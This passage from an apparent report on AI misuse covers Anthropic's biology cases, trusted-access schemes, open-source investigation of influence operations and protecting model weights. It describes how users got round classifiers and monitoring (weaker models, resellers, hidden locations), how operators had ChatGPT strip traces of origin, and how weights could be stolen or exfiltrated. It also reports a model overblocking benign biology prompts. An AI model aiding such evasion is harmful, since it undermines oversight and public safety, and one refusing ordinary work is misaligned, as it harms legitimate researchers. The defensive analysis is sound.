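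Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu in mammals. The researcher hid their location and used an anonymous email address, and Anthropic does not report how they were discovered. Stronger classifiers kept the work off Anthropic's better models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. If that is right, the classifiers reduced the help the researcher received, but monitoring still failed to stop weeks of troubling work on the models with weaker safeguards.

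In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the application focused on weakening the virus. The account had other warning signs. It used a random email address, shared internet infrastructure with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned, and turned out to be a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

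The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were experts studying new compounds. One of them asked Claude to keep the identities of certain proteins vague in official progress reports. Anthropic banned the researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, a rule the same work would not have broken in a supported region.

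Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The search gives a better sense of proportion than the five selected cases, but it covers only activity Anthropic could link to those institutions.

The investigators could not establish what the research was for. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya work in an interview reported in Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, went further than Anthropic's own evidence when he called the cases examples of "state-sponsored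 biological weapons developers" using AI.

### Why Anthropic wants verified access

Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot allow beneficial biology while preventing harmful biology. Biologists with opposite aims may send the same request, just as a programmer and an intruder may ask the same question, so the company needs to know who is asking.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. A classifier detected these questions, and the system passed them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. So better classifiers can remove a large share of the unnecessary blocks, especially for questions about health and education. But Anthropic kept the block on virology, toxicology and molecular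 design because it could not separate good uses from bad ones there, so professional biologists still could not use the model for much of their work.

The block is also incomplete. After the update, the system still sent dual-use requests to Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application. Anthropic considers Opus 5 much less useful to someone developing a weapon.

The proposed solution is trusted access programmes, which give people or organisations that pass a check access to capabilities that the company withholds from everyone else. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. In August, Anthropic said it was setting up the life-science programme with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists and security teams could apply for access to its strongest model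 through the two programmes. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions. The 30-day storage rule still applies by default, so approved users remain subject to monitoring.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out a similar scheme, open only to organisations. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and show that the research fits their institution's mission. They must also have controls against misuse by their own staff, name a person to oversee access, and report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

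Verification could also make monitoring more accurate. Suppose a company receives 10,000 dual-use biology requests, of which 10 are malicious. If 90% of the honest requests and none of the malicious ones move to a verified channel, the malicious share rises from 0.1% of all requests to about 1% of those remaining, so investigators would have far fewer innocent conversations to read for every real case.

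A malicious request might come from a verified user. An identity check can establish that someone works at a real institute without showing what the institute will do with the results. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have passed an identity check and truthfully described their work as they understood it.

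In the five cases, the researchers obtained help from models that Anthropic already offered to the public, often with work that its classifiers allowed. A programme that restricts only the strongest capabilities would not prevent this. Anthropic would have to require verification for more topics on its ordinary models, which would shut out more people. Even that might not be enough, because the operator in the chikungunya case had already found other companies' models to use instead.

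The evidence is therefore stronger for Anthropic's claim that classifiers are insufficient than for its claim that trusted access is "the only safe way" to offer advanced biological capabilities. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic describes combining filters, verified access and stored records, which is more convincing because each would supply information that the others lack. Anthropic has not published how often its verification programmes admit the wrong people or reject the right ones.

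### Who gets shut out

The safeguards have already hindered legitimate scientists. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched him to a weaker model at the start of nearly every session. In one session he had typed only "hello!", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. His complaint predates the August update. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

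Verified access would help many of these people, but it favours those who work for established institutions. A large university can name someone to monitor its staff's use of a model, while a small laboratory may struggle to. Sørensen notes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Anthropic's limits have also frustrated hobbyists, who have no institution to vouch for them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends matching restrictions to each tool's risk and makes equitable access an explicit aim. Under such a system, a hobbyist might lose access only to the most dangerous tools.

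Weber wants companies to deny the strongest models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, because he believes those countries are developing prohibited weapons. Anthropic's search found that most of the work it could link to adversarial state institutions was ordinary civilian science. A ban by country would stop that work along with the dangerous research, and it would probably be easiest to enforce against people who don't hide where they are.

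### Reliance on one company's judgement

The companies that set these restrictions also assess the danger that justifies them. In June 2026 an anonymous biologist objected to this in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's tests of biological risk, so the biologist examined a biology benchmark the company had released. The post lists several apparent errors, including a question about a human organ that seemed to use data from mice. The biologist concedes that some of the criticisms may be mistaken, and errors in a public benchmark do not prove that the private tests are wrong. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies, but readers can check the criticisms of the benchmark.

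Anthropic also has commercial interests in biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, said in September that the company had built its own laboratory. Anthropic has also announced plans to run drug programmes, although a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. The company may therefore have to decide whether scientists working on problems similar to its own can use its best models. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that it has abused this position. OpenAI's terms let it suspend an organisation's access in its "sole discretion", so a laboratory has little protection if OpenAI suspends it by mistake.

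The biological cases met similar doubts. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's claims although nobody can verify them. Weber and another outside expert, Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, read the report before publication and found it alarming. Volz describes them as reviewers of the report, which does not mean they examined the conversations behind it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold names, since publishing them might endanger scientists who have done nothing wrong. The authorities and AI companies that received its findings on the chikungunya case may be able to compare them with their own records, but the public cannot.

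## Open-source intelligence: finding misuse from outside the platform

The conversations behind a company's threat report stay private, but some misuse leaves traces that outsiders can examine using open-source intelligence (OSINT). Propaganda has to appear in public to influence anyone, and a criminal who sells access to a chatbot has to advertise it.

### Public, private and leaked information

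Threat intelligence is a broader term than OSINT. It means knowledge of who attacks, how, and with what infrastructure, drawn from both public and private sources. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. That lead was threat intelligence but not OSINT, because it came from another company rather than a public source.

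A provider's logs are private too, and outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish.

Leaked data is harder to classify. Once someone has posted stolen messages online, anyone can download them, but their writers never agreed to that and the thief may have altered them. Other material becomes public by accident. Bot Mutiny (2026), a news site about AI, summarises a BleepingComputer report on an attacker who used Claude agents against South Korean banks. Researchers found that the attacker had left server directories containing records of the Claude sessions open to the internet. An analyst who uses such material should say where it came from, so that readers can judge whether it is genuine and whether the analyst had a right to collect it.

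### From a question to a confidence statement

An OSINT investigation usually starts with a question, proceeds through collection, verification and attribution, and ends with a statement of confidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) is a good example because others can check much of the work.

OpenAI had found ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Russian and generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Public evidence could show whether the institute was what it claimed to be.

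The investigators collected the institute's web pages, its domain registration date and the social media posts that promoted it. Analysts normally save copies at this stage, because operators often delete pages once they know someone is looking. OpenAI sampled 36 of the website's articles, all linked to named experts.

The investigators searched for the text of 36 articles elsewhere and found that 34 were copies. The Migration Policy Institute had published one of the originals, but the Burke website credited it to an Australian professor of food science and used her photograph. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the sample, so the proportion may not hold for the whole site, but anyone can repeat the comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also found that the website listed at least three of its current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the Burke Institute.

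Attribution was more difficult. An article about German politics mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call a coalition of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The author had probably written in one of those languages and used machine translation, but that does not single out Russia. The stronger evidence came from OpenAI's records, which outsiders cannot examine. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic signs that they were Russian.

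OpenAI stated its confidence separately for different claims. It wrote that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how they were connected with the operators. Separate statements are useful because the evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others. The copying is close to certain, but who ordered the campaign has not been established.

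### What the main public sources reveal

Social media shows how far a campaign has spread, although follower counts can be misleading. In one OpenAI case, an X account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers. OpenAI noticed that the account had been created in 2014 under a different name, had posted for three days and had then been silent until mid-2024. Accounts with such a history have often been hijacked and repurposed, so the followers may never have chosen to read the new content.

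View counts are more informative when investigators also know where the posts came from. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes "Fish Food", an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar. A user generated seven tweets with a single ChatGPT prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since ChatGPT wrote all the tweets in one batch, the difference probably came from the accounts' audiences. One batch is a small sample, but it suggests that investigators should pay at least as much attention to who distributes AI-generated text as to the text itself.

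Investigators can check websites against public registers. The same report covers scammers who invented six law firms and offered to recover money for victims of earlier frauds. OpenAI found no sign that the firms had licences to practise, and some of their street addresses did not appear to exist.

Domain records show when someone registered a web address and sometimes the owner's name, although many owners pay a service to hide it. The Burke Institute's domain dated from February 2025, which is recent for an organisation that claimed a large circle of world-class experts. Hosting records identify the computer that serves the site. Two websites on the same server may belong to one operator, but this is weak evidence because hosting companies put many unrelated customers on the same machine.

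Criminal forums and markets show what people offer for sale and what buyers ask for, but sellers exaggerate. Google investigated Xanthorox, a hacking tool that its seller advertised as an independent AI model, and found that it relied on commercial ones. The companies whose models it used therefore had a chance to detect and block its requests. An analyst who believed the advertisement would have wrongly concluded that criminals had built a capable model that no company could monitor.

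Security companies' counts of forum posts need similar care. Suppose a company monitors 50 forums one year and finds 1,000 posts that mention AI hacking tools. The next year it monitors 100 forums and finds 2,000. The total has doubled, but the number of posts per forum has not changed. One seller may also repeat an advertisement on 20 forums, and other posts may be jokes, complaints or offers of tools that do not exist. To measure misuse, the company would have to remove duplicates, keep the set of forums constant and test some of the products. It may have little incentive to do this if it sells protection against these tools.

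Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, which makes similar cases easier to find, but they seldom provide independent confirmation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry on the Burke case, *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026). Its summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, describes what OpenAI identified. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, also attributes the findings to the company. Counting the report, the article and the database entry as three sources would therefore count one investigation three times. The AI Incident Database's entry on two Chinese campaigns, listed under *Communities debating AI data center development*, likewise begins with what "OpenAI reported".

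Researchers also search public code for leaked API keys, and the wider internet for AI agents operating outside human control.

### A campaign that one user described

Some people who run influence operations use ChatGPT for paperwork. In 2025, a Chinese operation that OpenAI called "Sneer Review" used it to write an internal performance review. According to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), an NPR report, the review closely matched what investigators saw the operation do on social media.

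OpenAI's February 2026 report develops this method much further. The company had banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, shortly before Sanae Takaichi became Japan's prime minister, the user had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against her. The plan included attacks on her immigration policy, accusations of far-right sympathies and complaints about US tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

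The status report listed hashtags that the operation claimed to have launched, including an odd Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for the phrase and found small numbers of posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were created in the same weeks, and they posted memes on the themes in the plan. None of this content seemed to come from OpenAI's models. The refusal had therefore not stopped the campaign, and OpenAI could find the posts only by searching outside its own platform.

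A rare phrase is better evidence than a common one, and Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the search = odds before × P(trace if the claim is true) / P(trace if the claim is false)

Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 1 that a claimed campaign took place. If it did, they have a 60% chance of finding its unusual hashtag, and if it did not, there is a 1% chance that somebody else used the phrase in the same way. Finding the hashtag therefore raises the odds to 60 to 1. A common complaint about high prices might appear with a probability of 95% if the campaign took place and 90% if it did not, so finding it would hardly change the odds. These figures are invented, and they bear only on whether the campaign existed. The user might have taken credit for somebody else's campaign, but that is less likely because the user described the themes about two weeks before the posts appeared.

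OpenAI found several more matches. The user claimed that colleagues had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of Chinese dissidents, and investigators found five accounts impersonating one of these dissidents, all created on 5 December 2024. The user also described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The same words appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024.

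Many other claims could not be tested. The user wrote that operators had sent violent images in private messages and filed thousands of false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. Only the social media companies could confirm that. The user also described operators disguising themselves as US immigration officials, which might leave no trace online.

The impact that investigators could measure was small. No YouTube video in the Takaichi campaign had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, the platforms had already removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts, so OpenAI probably saw only part of it. In another update, the user admitted that fewer than 150 of the unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. That figure is unverified, but the user had little reason to invent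 a failure.

### Dark Clark

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations, in which the operators' own claims were less reliable. The operators of the Russian one, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

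The reports described a research organisation called the Social Research Center, which studied relations between India and Latin America. The operators seem to have controlled it through an invented manager named Mia Clark. According to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper that relayed an NBC News story, OpenAI inferred this control from the operators' discussions of salaries, hiring and dismissals, which people merely watching the centre would not have decided. The centre's website was public, and Lautman, in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, puts its output at more than 60 articles. Local employees had done much of the research, apparently without knowing who employed them. A reader who checked the articles for copied text, the method that exposed the Burke Institute, would therefore have found little wrong.

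The operators also claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools in Lima, Peru, into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a leader of the independence movement, while many Poles revile him because his followers killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, another NPR report, adds that the Peruvian outlet Extra covered one such event at a school. After a Polish report, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

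The press coverage confirms that an event took place and that a politician reacted, but not how many schools took part. Without the chat logs, the coverage would have given readers little reason to suspect Russia.

Other claims had weaker support. During protests in Bolivia, the operators reported spreading a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company warned that the government would cut off the supply to La Paz. The government issued a denial, so the rumour had evidently reached officials, but the denial does not show who started it. Published accounts of the operation also differ. 24 Chasa describes fake recordings of a Ukrainian consul in Ecuador, while Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* refers to Ukraine's honorary consul in Panama. These may be separate fakes, or one account may be wrong.

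OpenAI had a specific reason to distrust the operators. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they had asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. A claim that matches a news story is weak evidence if the operator wrote it after finding the story, so investigators need to know which came first. A draft of a forged document is good evidence of authorship if it predates the document's appearance online, but anyone who reads the news could write a report after the event.

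OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to an organisation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports a possible connection to Politology, a reputed successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. One clue was that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation. This is at most suggestive, because they could have been asking about a rival or client rather than their employer.

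### Bogus Bylines

In the Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", operators used ChatGPT to improve articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Public searches confirmed most of the main claim. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, and the Middle East Monitor had published at least 21.

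One of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, called himself "an American freelance writer". According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*, X showed that the account had connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram placed the account in Iran. Any editor could have checked these location labels before publishing an article. The labels are not proof, because people can disguise their location, but an American writer has little reason to pretend to be in Iran.

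The operators also posted comments on social media, and their internal reports overstated how successful these were. The comments OpenAI found usually had fewer than 100 likes, views or replies, and many of those came from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI thought the activity resembled the work of a commercial firm. If that is right, the operators may have been exaggerating to keep a client.

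The table compares what operators in both cases claimed with what investigators could find in public.

| Claim in the operators' records | Public evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in Peru held events about Bandera | Press reports, including one of an event at a school | How many schools took part |
| A fake recording spread in Bolivia | An official denial | Who spread it, and how widely |
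| Operators ran a research centre | A website with more than 60 articles | Who paid for it |
| Invented journalists published articles | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Who ordered them, and how many people read them |
| Social media comments had an impact | Little engagement, much of it from the operation itself | Whether other comments did better |

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far content has spread beyond where the operators posted it. The third column gives OpenAI's own ratings.

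| Category | How far the content has spread | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | One of two Chinese campaigns on US technology policy, June 2026 |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | Bogus Bylines (comments) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (lower end), Fish Food (top end) |
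| 4 | Mainstream media | Bogus Bylines (articles) |
| 5 | Prominent public figures | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response, a call for violence or other concrete action | None |

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI placed in Category 5. The company published its first five cases in 2024 and rated none of them above Category 2, according to SC Media's *OpenAI report reveals threat actors using ChatGPT in influence operations*.

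Investigators can apply the scale to public evidence without surveying readers, but it records where content went, not how many people saw or believed it. OpenAI gave an earlier Chinese operation a 4 because it had planted articles in Latin American media, although OpenAI could not establish how much attention they received. A single event can also determine the rating. In the Iranian case, some of the articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a US news site, where anyone can post without staff review. Publishing there is more like posting on social media than having an article accepted by an editor, so those articles alone would hardly justify a 4.

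OpenAI says that, among the 30 influence operations it has exposed, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. If the company judged reach by the Breakout Scale, part of this pattern comes from how the scale is defined, because any operation that gets mainstream coverage rates at least a 4.

Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, devised the scale before he joined the company. OpenAI therefore rates its cases on a scale its own investigator devised, though the criteria are public and anyone can apply them. CyberScoop also points out that OpenAI was not neutral when it exposed a Chinese campaign against US data centres, because it wants to build them. OpenAI gave the two campaigns in that case low ratings of 1 and 2, so it did not use the scale to inflate a threat to its business.

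### Checking an attribution against other investigations

Published investigations can help test an attribution. Anthropic checked its attribution of activity it tracks as GTG-20006 against public reporting. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a public report from Anthropic enabled it to link an operation on Claude to people whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before.

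Agreement between investigators is most persuasive when they started from different evidence. If two companies each find the same operators in their own logs, that is stronger support than two reports that rely on one security firm's list of suspicious domains.

### Late discoveries and hidden misuse

Public evidence of misuse often appears long before anyone understands it. The Burke Institute's domain was 18 months old when OpenAI exposed the campaign, and the Iranian articles had been appearing for 15 months. False obituaries of the Chinese dissident Jie Lijian spread online in August 2023. Voice of America's Chinese service reported on them that October, but OpenAI did not publish the police-linked user's description of the hoax until February 2026. Even then, OpenAI could not attribute the X account it had found to a specific operation.

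Much misuse never reaches a public website. OpenAI's February report describes a Cambodian romance scam that advertised on social media and then moved its targets to Telegram. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify these figures. The advertisements were public, but the conversations and payments were not. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison may leave no public trace before using the poison.

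Even when AI-generated text is public, outsiders find it hard to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Operators occasionally reveal this themselves, as in 2024, when a Russian operation posted a Telegram comment that began "As an AI language model" and explained why ChatGPT could not play the requested character. Software for detecting AI writing is much less dependable than such slips. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), Naushad UzZaman of Blackbird.AI, a company that works on disinformation, said that no reliable detector existed and that many students had been punished because of false results. OpenAI avoids the problem by comparing public posts with its own logs. Outsiders have to rely on account histories, shared infrastructure and language mistakes, and a careful operator can use a model to remove the mistakes.

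Collecting public information can also intrude on people's privacy. A person's posts, photographs and workplace may each be harmless to publish, but together they can reveal where that person lives or whom they know. The people whom investigators are trying to expose also use these techniques. In another case from OpenAI's February report, users probably based in China asked ChatGPT for information about people in the United States and the locations of federal buildings. OpenAI's investigators now use AI agents to support their own open-source research, according to a summary of an OpenAI event. This lets them search more material, but it also makes it easier to collect information about people who have done nothing wrong.

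Investigators can limit the harm by publishing only what supports their findings. OpenAI mentioned the people in Israel who may have represented the Burke Institute but did not name them. It could not tell whether they knew about the Russian operators, so naming them might have damaged the reputations of people the operators had also deceived.

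## Protecting the model weights and the systems that hold them

Someone who steals the weights can get around both safety training and monitoring. As with an open-weight model, the thief can cheaply remove the refusals and run the model where the developer can't filter or log its use or ban the user's account. When weights are published, "those safeguards are gone," Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The same is true of a stolen copy, which the developer may not know exists.

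OSINT would still partly work, because outsiders could notice propaganda written with the stolen model or an advertisement for access to it. But investigators could no longer compare public posts with the developer's logs, which provided the best evidence in many of OpenAI's cases. The developer also couldn't recall the copy or correct its faults.

### RAND's attackers and routes

Later work builds on the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. RAND concentrated on weights because they are very expensive to produce but cheap to use. It cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with such a model. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

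Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets, because the files are very large and most people who work with a model never need to read them in full.

RAND divided attackers into five classes by their skill, money and existing access, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND also listed 38 ways to get at the weights, grouped into nine categories.

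| Category | Number of routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a hidden weakness in a login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software |
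| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's equipment |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, and used their opinions to score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. It assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed much more over espionage, physical intrusion and what the most capable states can do.

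These scores are informed opinion, and RAND thinks they may be too low. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would miss them.

### The five security levels

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes the measures of all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures |
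|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Software updates, multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and malicious insiders | Dedicated devices for the weights, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
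| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 lies mainly in the resources an attacker will commit to one target. The leading states can carry out more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. RAND says that a system at SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers in its class, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop those in its class.

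RAND offers the measures as benchmarks rather than a pass-or-fail test. A developer might implement almost every measure on the SL4 list and still lose its weights because it forgot about one copy. Spending more on software security also would not stop a bribed employee from stealing them.

The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. On the top two levels, their opinions ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop anybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist.

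### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed but do not necessarily endorse the whole document. The draft defines the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation.

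The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is meant mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company would get much of a model's value from using it internally, so it could keep the model on a network with no outside connection.

Within that network, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, but researchers can try unreviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network. The rooms have shielding against electronic eavesdropping and entrances with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must always be present.

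Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether encrypted links between distant facilities can withstand attacks by a state, or whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

### What each control stops

Developers start by keeping few copies of the weights. Every copy on a laptop or a forgotten server gives a thief another target, and developers can't monitor copies they don't know about. RAND treats central storage as a precondition for many of the other controls.

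Limiting staff access reduces the danger from insiders. RAND's security levels do not cover insiders until SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. The SL3 measures also help against outsiders, because an intruder who takes over an employee's computer gains that employee's access. Researchers can still use the model through an interface that runs it without letting them copy the weights.

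RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have direct access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights if they could, the probability that at least one person with access would do so is about 63% among 1,000 people and about 2% among 20.

Two-person approval reduces the risk further, because a dishonest employee can no longer act alone. In the invented example, at least two of the 20 would have to be willing, and the chance of that is about 0.02%. This assumes that dishonest employees end up in the group independently and by chance. But a foreign intelligence service could identify the 20 people and pressure two of them, and a busy colleague might approve a request without checking it. The draft standard therefore adds vetting and monitoring that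 become stricter as an employee's access grows, including interviews with the employee and referees.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing, which Tetali discussed for private monitoring, can also protect weights while the model runs, so that an intruder who controls the main computer cannot copy them from memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

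Hardware protection for model weights still had gaps in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of AI chips depends partly on a separate processor, and that chipmakers generally don't claim to protect against physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to get data out. Chips take years to design, so AI companies have to ask for better protection long before they need it.

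Supply-chain checks guard against equipment and software that were compromised before they arrived. A company can inspect components for tampering, test for counterfeits and buy from more than one supplier. For example, the draft standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between facilities, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It also requires companies to screen outside data before a model uses it, because an attacker could plant material that changes the model's behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect material planted by a skilled attacker.

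### How long it takes to copy a model

Limits on outgoing data assume that all the other controls have failed. They make use of the fact that weights are very large and the text a model writes is very small. The time needed to copy a model is:

time = 8 × N × b / r

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers), *b* is the number of bytes per parameter, and *r* is the connection speed in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each comes to 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at 100 megabits a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

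An intruder could finish the faster copy over a weekend, while the slower one would give the company three months to notice. The limit has to be built into the hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a limit set there. RAND includes hardware limits at SL4, and the draft standard puts one at the boundary of every enclave.

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about whether such limits help. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Their value probably depends on how the company uses the model. If a token takes up about four bytes, a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day. That might be enough for an internal research team, but a popular public service could need far more, and raising the limit would also let a thief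 copy the weights faster.

Even three months may not be long enough to detect a theft. RAND points out that most campaigns by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A thief could also reduce the weights to half a byte per parameter, which would lower the model's quality somewhat but cut the time to about 46 days. With ten separate connections of 1 megabit per second each, copying the full weights would take only nine days, so the company has to limit the total rate at which data leaves the enclave.

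A network limit does not prevent physical theft, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. RAND's higher security levels therefore ban personal devices near the weights and require frequent inspections. Thiergart and colleagues allow large transfers between enclaves only on encrypted physical media, so the people who carry those drives also need close supervision.

### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

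A limit on outgoing data would not protect the ideas behind a model. A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would pass through the 1-megabit connection in less than a tenth of a second, and an employee could remember it.

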